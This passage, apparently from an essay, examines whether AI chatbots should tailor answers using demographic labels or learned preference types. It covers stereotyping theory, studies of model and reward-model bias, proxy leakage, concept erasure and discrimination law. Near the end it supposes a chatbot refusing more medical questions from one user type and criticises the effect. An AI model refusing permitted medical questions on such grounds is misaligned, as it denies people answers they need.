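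Benjamin Eidelson's *Discrimination and Disrespect* (2015) connects individuality with autonomy. It holds that treating people as individuals means giving reasonable weight to evidence of how they have shaped their own lives, where it is available and relevant, and not disparaging their capacity to make their own choices. If the woman has told the chatbot that she worked as a pharmacist for thirty years, a system that goes by her age band alone does not give that evidence reasonable weight. This account comes closest to condemning only demographic labels, because a learned type at least derives from choices. But three clicks about index funds are hardly evidence of how someone has shaped her life, and a type-based system that ignored her career would fail as well. Both systems must also respect her capacity to choose, and giving her the short answer more or less assumes that she will leave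 the decision to her doctor.

Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen doubts that treating people as individuals rules out using statistics. In "'We Are All Different'" (2011), he argues that predictions from a person's own past also rest on generalizations, such as the assumption that people tend to repeat what they have done. Treating someone as an individual would then mean using all the relevant information that is reasonably available. On this view, a system that uses both a person's choices and age treats that person more individually than one that uses choices alone. Sorensen and colleagues found that models usually predicted best with both a value profile and demographics, which would support keeping demographic labels.

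Beeghly thinks Eidelson and Lippert-Rasmussen both avoid the absurd result that the lost child did something wrong, but that neither provides a successful general theory of wrongful stereotyping. She keeps the complaint about individuality but gives it a more limited role. That seems right for conditioning AI behavior, since a system could use every available fact about a person and still talk down to her.

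### Demeaning treatment and accurate beliefs

Deborah Hellman's *When Is Discrimination Wrong?* (2008) argues that treating people differently is wrong when it demeans them, which means treating them as having less moral worth than others. Whether an act demeans someone depends on its social meaning and on the power of the person who does it, and it can demean someone who doesn't feel insulted. For example, a school principal who seats students by race demeans some of them because of what racial separation has meant, while seating them by the first letter of their surname demeans no one.

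Health workers have a history of talking down to older patients, so a less detailed answer for people over 65 can seem demeaning in a way that the same answer for type A does not. Type A is more like the surnames. Under Hellman's account, conditioning on the age label therefore tends to be wrong and conditioning on the type tends to be acceptable, but the content also matters. A larger font for people over 65 demeans nobody, while an answer that began "Don't worry about the details, dear" would be demeaning whether it was based on age or type.

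In work such as "The Wrongs of Racist Beliefs" (2019), Rima Basu argues that a belief can wrong someone even when the evidence supports it. Philosophers often discuss this using the case of the historian John Hope Franklin. In 1995 he was hosting a dinner at his club in Washington when a woman handed him her coat check and told him to bring her coat. In the usual telling, nearly all the other Black men in the building were staff, so her guess had statistical support. Most people still think she owed him an apology for more than a factual mistake.

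Basu's work suggests two explanations, which lead to different conclusions about types. One is that a history of racism makes errors morally worse, so a belief about someone's race needs stronger evidence than an ordinary belief. This counts against race labels, less against age labels, and hardly at all against a learned type with no history of discrimination. The other is that people owe it to one another not to treat each other merely as things to predict. This counts against both demographic labels and learned types, and it may rule out too much, since any helpful answer involves some guess about what the person wants. Even if a chatbot has no beliefs, the objection can still apply to a developer who decides what older users can handle.

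The worst problem with the answer about blood thinners, though, is that it omits the risk of bleeding, which the woman needs to know about to choose. That omission would be wrong even if the system had shortened the answer at random. If the three sentences included the risk, there would be little to object to in the type-based version, and the age-based version would be much less objectionable than it is now. Developers could reasonably let a description of the user change the wording and order of a medical answer, but not which risks it mentions.

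### What models do when they receive a label

When a developer puts a demographic label in a prompt, the language model supplies a generalization about the group from its training. Nobody has stated this generalization, so a philosopher can't directly ask whether it is true, but researchers can infer what it is by comparing the model's answers with those of real people from the group.

*LLM-as-a-Demographic* did this for 23 open-weight models, using 43,402 ratings of how intimate, offensive or polite a text was. Eleven of the models came in both a base version, trained only to continue text, and an instruction-tuned version, trained further to follow requests. The researchers compared the full spread of a group's ratings with the probabilities the model gave to the five points on the scale.

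They measured the gap with the earth mover's distance, which is the smallest amount of movement that turns one distribution into another. For example, eight people rated a Reddit comment about laws on women's bodies. Two of the four men gave it the second-lowest rating for offensiveness and two gave it the middle one. Two of the women gave it the lowest rating, one the middle and one the highest. The averages are identical. To turn the women's ratings into the men's, the two lowest ratings each have to move up one step and the highest has to move down two. That makes four steps for four people, a distance of 1. The similarity score is

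s = 1 − distance / 4

since 4 is the largest distance possible on a five-point scale. The men and women therefore have a similarity of 0.75, although a comparison of averages would treat them as the same.

When the large model Llama 70B was asked to rate this comment as a woman would, it put 84% of its probability on the lowest rating. The label increased its similarity to the women's ratings only slightly, from 0.64 to 0.67. A man's label increased its similarity to the men's ratings from 0.76 to 0.91.

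Across all the texts, adding a demographic label brought the base models' predictions closer to every group's ratings. In the instruction-tuned models, it brought predictions slightly closer to the ratings of White and male raters but further from those of Black, Asian and female raters. The decline was largest for offensiveness, where similarity to Black raters fell by 0.074, equivalent to moving about 30% of the probability one step further from their real ratings. Larger models did no better. Even without a label, the models were closer to White and college-educated raters, so leaving the label out doesn't make a model neutral.

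The two versions of a model share their original training text, so the researchers suggest that instruction tuning causes the unequal effect. But the improvement in the base models is weaker evidence than it looks, because it came partly from correcting a general error. Without a label, the base models overestimated how offensive people would find the comments, and most labels lowered their ratings regardless of which group the label named.

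Subtracting one label's effect from another's removes any effect the two share. The table shows these differences, calculated from the study's average ratings on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Difference in average rating | Real raters | Base models | Instruction-tuned models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensiveness, Black minus White | +7.0 | +7.5 | +10.6 |
| Offensiveness, women minus men | −0.3 | +1.8 | +4.3 |
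| Politeness, Black minus White | +2.9 | −3.2 | −4.8 |
| Politeness, women minus men | −0.4 | +0.2 | −1.1 |
| Intimacy, Black minus White | +4.3 | +1.9 | +4.7 |
| Intimacy, women minus men | +2.9 | +0.8 | +1.4 |

The base models reproduced the racial difference in offensiveness ratings almost exactly, while the instruction-tuned models exaggerated it by half. Women and men rated the comments alike, but both kinds of model predicted that women would find them more offensive, and instruction tuning more than doubled this false gap. So instruction tuning seems to strengthen some stereotypes, but not to create all of them. On intimacy, though, the tuned models were closer to the real differences than the base models were. On politeness, both kinds of model reversed the racial difference.

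### More labels and flatter groups

*Demographic Prompting at Scale* (Kamruzzaman, Das and Kim, 2026) tested every combination of the demographic labels in each dataset, using five models and five rating tasks. Agreement with human raters was usually highest with one to three labels and fell when the prompt contained all of them. This suggests that a fuller description does not necessarily make a model treat someone more as an individual. On toxicity, Mistral did best with sexual orientation and political affiliation, which raised its agreement from 0.276 to 0.323 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. On politeness, adding race lowered one model's agreement from 0.349 to 0.252 and another's from 0.244 to 0.101.

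These peaks somewhat overstate how well the small sets work. Eight labels make 28 pairs and 56 trios but only one full set, and the best of 56 attempts will tend to look good by luck. Luck can't explain everything, since there are 70 combinations of four labels, which gives sets of that size the most chances to score well by luck. For most of the models, the full set also did significantly worse on toxicity than the best small one. Kamruzzaman and colleagues also found that the labels with the most influence on people's ratings weren't reliably the ones that helped the models.

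Models also tend to portray members of a group as too similar. *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (Angelina Wang, Jamie Morgenstern and John Dickerson, 2025) tested this with four models and 3,200 participants with 16 demographic identities. When a model answered as a member of a group, its answers were often closer to what outsiders imagined members would say than to what members themselves said, and they were less varied than real people's answers. Wang and her coauthors attribute both problems to training. Text on the internet rarely states who wrote it, so a model learns about a group partly from what others write about it. Training also rewards the most likely continuation, which favors typical views over unusual ones.

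Training a model on a group's own answers helps it avoid portraying the group as outsiders see it, but doesn't necessarily make its portrayal more varied. In *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy*, Zhao, Xiao and colleagues (2026) trained four models on the survey answers of 13 American groups, such as Republicans, women and people on low incomes. For each question, they rewarded the model for arguing for the group's most common answer over any other. If 40% of a group chose one answer and 35% chose another, the model would be trained to reject the second answer as firmly as one that nobody chose. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that a model trained this way represents a group's most common view and not its range of views.

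The training achieved its aim. On questions where groups disagreed, the models gave their own group's most common answer 29% of the time before training and 41% after. Putting the label in the prompt raised the rate only to 30%.

Training on a group's survey answers also changed behavior that the surveys hadn't covered. Zhao and colleagues gave the models posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. They chose cases in which the community had said yes and removed posts that revealed the writer's group. Training on Republicans' answers made all four models less validating toward the writers, although nobody had asked Republicans whether they wanted a less sympathetic chatbot. Training on Democrats' answers made three of the four more validating. Labels in the prompt also shifted the models' behavior, although they barely improved the match with the group's opinions.

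This result about stereotyping is weaker than it may seem, because the models may have carried over a moral view, for instance about what people owe their families, and judged the writers by it. Zhao and colleagues also can't say whether the group mattered or only the particular set of answers. They suggest repeating the training on randomly chosen groups of respondents, which would be a good test.

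### Reward models that favor stereotypes

Systems that never use a label can still learn stereotypes from the reward model. One test in *Reward Model Perspectives* includes a question about who planted a bomb, given only that a Christian and a Muslim both fled after the bombing. The right answer is that nobody can tell. One of the seven open reward models in the study did not give the top score to this kind of answer on any question in the test, and the seven differed a good deal in how often they favored the stereotyped answer. Adding a demographic description to the prompt barely brought the models' scores closer to the group's opinions. On a separate test of stereotypes, it made two of the five models tested more likely to favor the stereotyped text and one less likely. Most of these data date from 2024.

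Later reward models have improved unevenly. Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026), in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, had reward models choose between a stereotyped sentence and one that contradicted the stereotype. Of 16 dedicated reward models, 12 significantly favored gender stereotypes and 12 favored occupational stereotypes, and none significantly favored the contradicting sentences in either category. On race, seven favored the stereotypes and seven favored the contradicting sentences.

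An average over all these subjects can look almost neutral. Skywork-8B, a popular reward model, chose the stereotyped sentence about 51% of the time overall, but 64% of the time for gender and 58% for occupation, compared with 43% for race and 40% for religion. A developer who relied on a single test could also easily miss a bias. Ghazaryan and Dönmez also found that another model showed almost no gender bias on a test with pronouns, yet had the strongest preference for gender stereotypes among the five they studied closely.

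In a separate experiment, Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, studied the effects of using a reward model in training. They wrote pairs of prompts that differed only in the demographic group mentioned, such as a woman or a man, and selected the pairs where this shouldn't affect the answer. Ordinary reinforcement learning made the answers more helpful, but it also widened the differences between paired answers. The reward model gave higher scores to answers written for the group in the prompt than to those written for the other group, even after the researchers had swapped the demographic words. Because the training method compares only answers to the same prompt, a constant bonus for one group cancels out. But the language model still learns the reward model's preference for giving different groups different kinds of answer.

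To reduce the effect, Demir and colleagues scored both sets of answers under the same prompt, with the demographic words swapped, and penalized any gap between the average scores. The penalty slowed the growth of the differences but did not stop it. They used a small model and only two races and two genders, and they had other language models judge the open-ended answers. Even so, their work gives another reason to leave a label out of the prompt when it has no bearing on the question. If the reward model gives higher scores to answers tailored to the label, further training will strengthen the tailoring.

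### Faulty labels and faulty associations

Most of this evidence concerns models that infer a label's meaning from their training. A developer can largely avoid relying on such inferences by fitting the reward to ratings from the group itself. Women and men rated the Reddit comments alike, so a reward model fitted to their ratings would learn no difference between them beyond sampling error. Developers can also check for caricature by comparing how much a label changes the model's output with how much the real groups differ. If the label changes the output by much more, the model is acting on a caricature. Blum's objection that the generalization is false applies most strongly to labels in prompts, and evidence from fitted models can't justify using labels that way.

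Better data wouldn't answer the other objections. A label that is accurate on average still misdescribes many members of the group. Giving older people shorter medical answers has the same social meaning however carefully the developer measured their preferences, and Basu's objection applies to accurate beliefs as well as false ones. These problems come from using labels at all, and how serious they are depends on the label and what the system does with it.

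### Stereotypes from a few ratings

Learned preference types can be stereotypes too. Blum imagines a man named Jim who decides that Finnish-Americans are dishonest after bad experiences with a few of them. Jim's culture has no such stereotype, but his belief works as a familiar stereotype would. He expects the next Finnish-American he meets to be dishonest, and treats an honest one as an exception. A stereotype therefore doesn't need to exist in the culture already, and a system can form one about people no one else thinks of as a group.

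The generalization about type A could easily be false for medicine. Suppose that members of type A choose the concise answer 80% of the time overall, but only 40% of the time when the question is medical. This could happen if medical questions make up one in twenty of the ratings and members choose the concise answer about 82% of the time on everything else. Since members would usually prefer the longer answer to a medical question, the system could be 95% sure that the woman in Leeds belongs to type A and still have no good reason to shorten her medical answer.

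A user's assignment to a learned type can also become hard to reverse. In the two-type example, a user who has picked 20 concise answers in a row would have to pick 16 detailed ones before the system rated her as more likely to be type B. That is reasonable if her tastes are stable, but not if she has just received a diagnosis and now wants detailed answers. If the system shows her only concise answers, she can't pick a detailed one, and the absence of detailed picks will look like a preference for concise answers.

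Developers can reduce these risks by learning preferences separately for each topic, giving recent choices more weight, and occasionally offering an answer that doesn't fit the user's type. These methods don't require demographic data, but if people over 65 are especially common in type A, giving that type short medical answers will still affect them disproportionately.

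## Whether learned types act as proxies for protected attributes

A proxy is a variable that carries information about a protected attribute, so a system that uses it can treat people differently based on that attribute without naming it. For example, a preference type that is especially common among people over 65 is a proxy for age. How often learned types are proxies depends mostly on what people rated, and how much this matters depends on what the system does with the type.

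### Leaving a label out

Researchers call withholding protected attributes from a model "fairness through unawareness". This prevents explicit discrimination, in which a rule mentions race or gender, but does little about other discrimination because other data usually contain the same information. For example, an address can reveal race in a segregated city, and a first name usually reveals gender. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues called this redundant encoding in *Fairness Through Awareness* (2012).

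Deleting the revealing fields one by one doesn't solve the problem, because many inputs that are each only slightly informative can together reveal a protected attribute. Suppose that women pick the first of two answers 55% of the time and men 50%, on each of 200 unrelated questions. With equal numbers of women and men, one answer would let someone guess a rater's gender correctly 52.5% of the time. All 200 answers would raise this to about 76%. Real people's answers to different questions are correlated, so the true gain would be smaller, but the algorithms that learn types use this sort of record.

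A type condenses the record, so assigning someone to one of K types conveys at most log₂ K bits of information about anything. But even two types can completely encode gender or any other binary attribute, since that takes only one bit. A user embedding of dozens or hundreds of numbers can convey far more.

### A proxy that an accuracy test misses

Suppose a chatbot has 1,000 users, 200 of whom belong to protected group a. The system has learned two types from ratings, and type 2 includes 60% of group a and 20% of everyone else.

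| | Group a | Everyone else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | 80 | 640 | 720 |
| Type 2 | 120 | 160 | 280 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

Members of group a get type 2's treatment three times as often as other users. Yet by the standard measure of shared information, type and group hardly seem related:

I(type; group) = Σ p(t, g) · log₂ [ p(t, g) / (p(t) · p(g)) ] ≈ 0.08 bits

The sum runs over the four combinations of type and group. Knowing for certain whether someone belongs to group a would take 0.72 bits of information, and the type provides about 12% of that.

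An auditor might instead train a classifier to guess group membership from type and check its accuracy. Group a makes up 11% of users in type 1 and 43% in type 2. Both shares are below half, so the classifier guesses "not a" for everyone and is right 80% of the time, the same as it would be without the type. An auditor who looked only at accuracy would wrongly conclude that type is unrelated to group membership.

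The classifier would start predicting "a" for type 2 only if members of the group made up more than half of that type. If the group makes up a share p of all users, its members would have to be in type 2 more than (1 − p)/p times as often as other people. This threshold is 4 times as often for a group that makes up 20% of users and 19 times for one that makes up 5%, so accuracy is least informative about the smallest minorities.

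Comparing the two rates, 60% and 20%, avoids this problem. So does the AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen member of the group gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-member, with ties counting as half. A useless score gets 0.5. For a variable with two values, He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, give the formula

AUROC = 1/2 + |β|/2

where β is the difference between the two rates. In the example β is 0.4, so the AUROC is 0.70, and an auditor would notice.

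### Three meanings of "proxy"

People who call a type a proxy can mean any of these:

- A correlate, which occurs together with the attribute more often than chance would produce, for whatever reason. Type 2 is a correlate of group a.
- An effect, which the attribute or other people's reactions to it help to bring about. Eyesight often declines with age, so some older people may choose short answers because long ones are tiring to read on a screen.
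- A stand-in, which is useful to the system only because it carries information about the attribute.

Suppose that a bank runs the chatbot, group a consists of Muslims, and type 2 prefers formal answers. Half of the Muslim users ask about interest-free mortgages, compared with 5% of the others, and a preference for formality makes no difference within either group. The bank would still find that 24% of type 2 users ask about these mortgages, compared with only 10% of type 1 users. If it advertised them to type 2, it would be using a preference for formal answers as a proxy for religion. It could detect this by comparing the types within each religious group, where the difference disappears.

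The legal scholars Anya Prince and Daniel Schwarcz, in *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data* (2020), reserve the term "proxy discrimination" for roughly this case, in which a neutral-looking practice is useful at least partly because it tracks a protected group. A type is rarely just a stand-in for a protected attribute when it predicts the kind of rating it was learned from. The danger arises when a developer reuses it for something else, as the bank does. In much of the argument about proxies, critics show that a type correlates with a protected attribute and defenders deny that it is a stand-in for one, though both can be right.

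### What learned clusters match

Researchers can check directly whether clusters correlate with demographics when a dataset includes demographic labels that the clustering did not use. Sorensen and colleagues did this for the two datasets where their clusters predicted best. On OpinionQA, a collection of American opinion polls, one of the two clusters was almost exclusively self-described conservatives and the other was mostly self-described liberals. But on DICES, where people judged the toxicity of chatbot conversations, the four clusters appeared in nearly the same proportions in every recorded demographic group.

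The DICES result is encouraging, but the dataset is small. Its 160 raters would average at most 40 per cluster. A group that made up a quarter of all raters would have about 10 members in a typical cluster, and 14 would be well within the range of chance. A moderate skew could therefore go undetected. Sorensen and colleagues mention two other studies, both from 2024, that clustered people by their responses and also found that the clusters cut across demographic groups.

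Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found a different result in a larger dataset, in which 1,481 people had rated the sentiment of texts on a five-point scale. In *You Are What You Annotate*, they represented each annotator by an average of the labels that person had chosen for other texts, sorted these averages into five clusters, and compared the clusters with the annotators' recorded demographics. The most prevalent demographic features varied from cluster to cluster.

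Because the average ignores which text received which label, these clusters partly reflect how people use a rating scale, such as whether they avoid its extremes. Even that habit may therefore correlate with demographics. But Deng and colleagues chose five clusters by looking at a plot, and with that many clusters and many features, some differences would appear by chance. In ratings of tweets about Black Lives Matter, elections and COVID, they found that annotators formed a spectrum instead of clusters. They suggest that the spectrum reflects political beliefs, but that dataset has no demographic information to check this against.

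The paper's ethics statement argues that the method protects annotators' privacy because it doesn't rely on demographic features. This argument applies fairness through unawareness to privacy, and the paper's own clusters are evidence against it.

The contrast between OpinionQA and DICES is consistent with the fact that shared information is symmetrical. If people's ideology helps to predict their answers, their answers must also help to predict their ideology. Learned types are therefore most likely to reproduce a label that predicts answers well, as political affiliation does for political opinions. They should reveal less about labels that predict poorly, although weak signals can still add up over many ratings.

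### Gender in movie ratings

Recommender systems offer older evidence, since they learn people's tastes from ratings much as preference models do. In *BlurMe* (2012), Udi Weinsberg and colleagues showed that they could infer users' gender with high accuracy from movie ratings alone, provided that a relatively small number of other users had disclosed theirs. In *Encoded but Exposed*, Beková and Alves (2026) cite later work in which attackers recovered private attributes from recommender systems' user embeddings. They also point out that a few ratings can be distinctive enough to identify a person in an anonymized dataset, and someone who has identified a user can look up her age or ethnicity elsewhere.

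An attacker may not need the ratings. Hayder (2026), in *Inferring Sensitive Attributes from Knowledge Graph Embeddings*, tried to infer a user's gender from only the movies a system recommended to them. With ten recommendations, the attack was right for 71% of users on both Yahoo Movies and MovieLens. With five, it was right for 70% on Yahoo Movies and 63% on MovieLens. With lists of random movies, accuracy fell to between 51% and 53%.

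Hayder compares these figures with a baseline of 50%, which is too low. About 71% of the people in this version of MovieLens are men, so guessing "man" every time would match the attack's best result there. The lower score on random lists doesn't show that the attack learned anything about individual users. Most people who rated the popular movies were men, so the attack could have learned to answer "man" for any list of popular movies, and it would then fail on random ones. An AUROC would have been more informative. Hayder describes the experiments as preliminary, and the evidence from ratings themselves is stronger.

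### Facebook's audiences without protected fields

The best-known test of unawareness in a working product involves Facebook's advertising tools. An advertiser could upload a list of people, called the source audience, and Facebook's Lookalike Audiences tool would find other users who resembled them. In March 2018 the National Fair Housing Alliance and others sued Facebook for letting landlords and real estate brokers exclude protected groups from housing ads. Under a settlement a year later, Facebook built a version of the tool for housing, credit and job ads, called Special Ad Audiences. Its algorithm ignored users' age, gender, relationship status, religious views, school, political views, zip code and the "interested in" field of their profile.

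Sapiezynski, Ghosh and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms that "Don't See Color"*, gave both tools the same deliberately skewed source audiences, each with 10,000 people from the public voter records of New York or North Carolina. To measure gender and age, they ran a plain advertisement for Google's search engine and used Facebook's report of who saw it. Facebook doesn't report race or party, so for these they estimated how many voters from a separate, much larger list were in each audience.

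| Source audience | What they measured | Lookalike | Special Ad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | Women among those who saw the ad | 96.1% | 91.2% |
| Black voters | Share of listed Black voters included | 61.0% | 62.3% |
| Black voters | Share of listed White voters included | 16.0% | 12.3% |
| White voters | Share of listed Black voters included | 16.9% | 10.4% |
| White voters | Share of listed White voters included | 42.0% | 35.8% |
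| Democrats | Share of listed Democrats included | 51.6% | 42.2% |
| Democrats | Share of listed Republicans included | 31.8% | 25.8% |

Removing the protected fields made little difference. Age followed the same pattern as gender. The figures for race and party are only suggestive, because most members of each audience were not on the voter lists. When Sapiezynski and colleagues repeated the race test with 20 separate samples of each group, the skew persisted in Special Ad Audiences but was slightly weaker than in Lookalike Audiences.

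They then acted as an employer looking for people who resembled its existing staff, using Facebook's own employees as the source audience. Men made up 88% of those who saw the resulting job ad, compared with 54% for an audience based on random phone numbers, a skew that an employer might well have chosen the tool to avoid. Men aged 25 to 34 alone made up 48%, compared with 15%.

Most of these source audiences were deliberately extreme, and nobody gives EM-DPO a list of only women. The experiments show that online behavior data contain enough information to reproduce a demographic skew already in the source audience, but not that an algorithm will find one unprompted. The job ad is closer to ordinary use because its skew came from a real workforce. A developer who learns preference types from a product's unrepresentative early users would be in a similar situation.

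Skew can also come from other parts of the system. Sapiezynski and colleagues targeted ads for different jobs at the same audience, which was roughly balanced by gender. Women made up 72% of those who saw an ad for supermarket jobs, and men made up 66% of those who saw one for artificial intelligence jobs. Facebook's software introduced this skew after the audience was fixed, when it decided which ad suited which person.

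Because Special Ad Audiences ignored the fields it was supposed to ignore, Sapiezynski and colleagues did not accuse Facebook of breaking the settlement. In June 2022 the United States Department of Justice sued Facebook's parent company, Meta, and announced a new settlement the same day. Meta agreed to retire Special Ad Audiences by the end of the year and to reduce the differences between the people eligible to see a housing ad and those who actually see it. Special Ad Audiences had ignored protected attributes, but the system Meta introduced in its place in 2023 estimates the racial makeup of an ad's audience from surnames and places of residence.

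### Language models that guess who is asking

In a chatbot, the language model itself is the component most likely to reintroduce demographics. *Reading Between the Prompts* (Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández, 2025) tests whether models infer users' demographics from stereotypes. In its 14,000 templated conversations, a simulated user gives an introduction, with or without stating their age, gender, race or social class, and then asks for six pieces of advice. The topics are either neutral, such as bread, or stereotypical of a group, such as miso soup for Asian people or beer for men.

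The researchers used a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to find out what the model had inferred about the user. They trained it on introductions in which the user either stated an attribute or gave no information. After six rounds of stereotypically Asian topics, the probe classified the user as Asian in 98.8% of conversations with Gemma 2 9B, compared with 7.4% after neutral topics. With Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 24.6% and zero.

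An auditor who only asked the models direct questions would have missed almost all of this. When the user asked outright what her race or gender was, the answers named the stereotyped group at most 2% of the time. Indirect questions sometimes exposed the guess. After a conversation on stereotypically Asian topics, when the user asked for a story about a festival from her own culture, Llama wrote about Korean street food and K-pop.

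Stereotypes sometimes outweighed a user's stated identity. With Gemma, when users introduced themselves as White or non-binary but raised topics associated with another group, the probe chose the stereotyped group 56% to 74% of the time and the stated group only 24% to 39%. Gender was the weakest category for all three models in the study, and the probe assigned Llama's users the wrong gender in up to 38.6% of conversations.

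These conversations packed six stereotypes into a few minutes, which few real users would do, and the models were small ones released in 2024. A probe also shows only that the information is present, not that the model uses it. The festival story is weak evidence of harm, since any specific answer to that request required a guess. Still, a developer who assigns a user to a type without any demographic data might describe her tastes in the prompt, and so give the model the cues it uses to guess her gender. Value profiles use this kind of text, though their usual content, such as tolerance for profanity, is less obviously stereotyped than a hobby.

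### Removing the attribute

If leaving out the label isn't enough, a developer can try to remove the information itself. In adversarial training, a second network, the attacker, tries to predict the protected attribute from each user's embedding. The encoder that produces the embeddings learns to predict preferences while making the attacker fail:

minimize over the encoder: preference loss − λ · attacker's loss

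The attacker, meanwhile, adjusts to minimize its own loss. The weight λ determines how much accuracy the developer will give up to conceal the attribute. A large λ removes the preference information related to the attribute, including what the system needs to serve people, while a small λ leaves the attribute easy to recover. Even if this attacker fails to recover the attribute, a stronger one might succeed.

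Concept erasure edits the embeddings after training. LEACE, a widely used method, changes them as little as possible while making the average embedding the same in every group. On the data used to fit LEACE, no linear classifier can then predict the attribute better than a constant guess, although nonlinear classifiers may.

He and colleagues prove that equal averages also introduce prediction error whenever the attribute is associated with what the system is supposed to predict. Suppose, with the earlier numbers, that 60% of group a and 20% of everyone else like concise answers. A perfect score would be 1 for everyone who likes them and 0 for everyone who doesn't, so it would average 0.6 in group a and 0.2 elsewhere. Erasure has to make these averages equal, for example by lowering every score in group a by 0.4.

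| | Likes concise answers | Doesn't like them | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group a | 0.6 | −0.4 | 0.2 |
| Everyone else | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 |

Among people who like concise answers, the score now reveals exactly who belongs to group a, which it didn't before, though an auditor who compared only the averages would be satisfied. He et al. call this conditional leakage. The system also serves group a worse. The gap between a member of group a who likes concise answers (0.6) and a non-member who doesn't (0.0) has shrunk from 1 to 0.6, so once the scores contain some noise, the system will more easily mistake the first for the second.

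Their theorem shows that a better method of erasure can't avoid this. If preference and group are associated, any linear score that predicts the preference and has the same average in both groups must differ by group for people with the same preference. Even perfect erasure, which would make the embedding statistically independent of the group, has this flaw if the embedding retains any information about the preference.

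The main experiment used chest X-rays. Hospitals may want to share embeddings of these images so that others can train models to detect a collapsed lung, without revealing which patients have had a chest tube inserted. Of the images with a tube, 88% also showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of the rest. After LEACE, an attacker could still detect the tube among patients with the same diagnosis, with an AUROC of 0.771, compared with 0.870 before erasure. An auditor who did not compare patients with the same diagnosis would be reassured, because a linear probe for the tube scored exactly 0.5 on the data used to fit LEACE, and the best attack on new data scored 0.804, below the 0.886 that anyone could get from the diagnosis alone. Erasure also reduced a linear model's AUROC for the collapsed lung itself from 0.907 to 0.731.

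He and colleagues propose an alternative to LEACE that removes only the differences between people who share the same diagnosis. This restored the linear model's AUROC to 0.865, with conditional leakage of 0.767, about the same as under LEACE. Neither method stopped nonlinear attackers.

Medical images are very different from chat preferences, and the association in this case was unusually strong. He and colleagues also tested 85 pairs of attributes in photographs of faces, where most associations were weak. Accuracy fell only slightly, but LEACE still left 91% to 97% of the conditional leakage. For preference types, erasure should therefore reduce accuracy little when a type hardly correlates with a protected attribute, and much more when the correlation is strong, which is the case that worries critics most.

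Other ways of removing the attribute have similar drawbacks. Hayder replaced some recommended movies with random ones. On Yahoo Movies, replacing three of the five lowered the attack's success from 70% to 65% and cut the quality of the recommendations, as scored by the system, by 39%. Neplenbroek and colleagues edited the models' internal activity. Pushing it toward the identity a user had stated worked well, but pushing it toward "no information" when the user had stated none generally made indirect answers mention the stereotyped group more often.

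Fitting an eraser or training an attacker network also requires examples labeled with the protected attribute. A developer who adopted learned types to avoid collecting people's race or religion would still have to collect that information from at least a sample of people, or guess it.

### Whether the correlation does any harm

Defenders of learned types reply that none of this needs fixing if the type changes only what its members want. Suppose the 120 members of group a in type 2 and the 160 other people in that type all like concise answers. Group a then gets concise answers three times as often as everyone else, and nobody has cause to complain. Forcing the rates to match would mean sending long answers to 80 members of group a who like concise ones, or concise answers to 320 people outside the group who don't. He et al. rely on similar reasoning when they permit whatever the diagnosis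 itself reveals and object only to what the embedding adds.

I think this reply works for length, tone and format if the system sorts each group equally well. But suppose 30 of the 120 members of group a in type 2 prefer detailed answers, while only 8 of the other 160 people in that type do. Then 25% of the group's members in that type would get answers they don't want, compared with 5% of the others. This could easily happen to a minority with unusual tastes, since reward models tend to predict rare preferences less well. To check for this, an auditor would have to compare people who have the same preferences but belong to different groups.

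The reply fails when one type gets worse answers in a way its members didn't choose. People in type 2 chose brevity, but suppose their model was trained on less data and 10% of its answers contain a factual error, compared with 5% for type 1. Members of group a would then get errors in 8% of their answers and everyone else in 6%.

There is some evidence that the quality of answers differs between groups when models guess who a user is. Neplenbroek and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Yida Chen and colleagues in which users whom a model took to be men got longer and more detailed answers than women did. That difference might be defended on the grounds that men may like longer answers, but the same defense doesn't apply to another study they cite, by Anjali Kantharuban and colleagues (2024). In that study, recommendations of neighborhoods and colleges were a poorer match for where people actually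 live and study when the user was Black than when the user was White. Both studies concern guesses about demographics, not learned types, but a type that correlates with race could produce the same result.

More guarded answers are a harder case, because some people rate caution highly, as the more sensitive DICES raters did. A chatbot might refuse 20% of medical questions from a type made up of such people and 5% from a more tolerant type. If the sensitive type were distributed like type 2 in the example, the chatbot would refuse 14% of medical questions from group a and 8% from everyone else.

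DICES raters judged a chatbot's conversations with other people, so a sensitive rater's ratings are evidence about the rules she would set for everyone, and very weak evidence that she wants refusals herself. She may think a chatbot shouldn't discuss overdoses with strangers and still need to know how much of her own painkiller is safe to take. Because the DICES clusters cut across demographic groups, refusals based on them might affect every group equally, but a refusal would still deny her an answer she needs.

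Bad service can also create a preference. If a chatbot often misreads a regional dialect, its long answers to people who write in it will contain more misunderstandings than its short ones, so those users may sensibly learn to pick the short ones. The system would then assign them to the type that prefers brevity. Their satisfaction might even rise, making it harder for the developer to notice that the chatbot was misreading them.

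## What discrimination and data protection law allows

In discrimination law, direct discrimination (disparate treatment in the United States) means treating someone less favorably because of a protected attribute, such as sex or race. Indirect discrimination (disparate impact) means applying a seemingly neutral rule that puts members of a protected group at a particular disadvantage without adequate justification. Using a demographic label usually raises the question of direct discrimination, because the system acts on the attribute itself. A learned type isn't defined by sex or race, but using it may still affect one group more than another, so it usually raises the question of indirect discrimination.

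### A job adviser with a label and one with a type

Suppose 500 men and 500 women with similar qualifications ask a job-advice assistant what to apply for. One version of the assistant, which has each user's gender in its prompt, mentions management-track jobs to 72% of the men and 56% of the women.

Another version of the assistant has no record of users' gender. It has learned two types of user from their ratings, and one type tends to pick answers about predictable hours. The assistant mentions management jobs to 40% of that type and 80% of the other.

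| | Women | Men | Share who hear about management jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictable-hours type | 300 | 100 | 40% |
| Other type | 200 | 400 | 80% |
| Share who hear about management jobs | 56% | 72% | 64% |

Both versions produce the same gap between women and men, but a court would treat them very differently.

### Fields the laws cover

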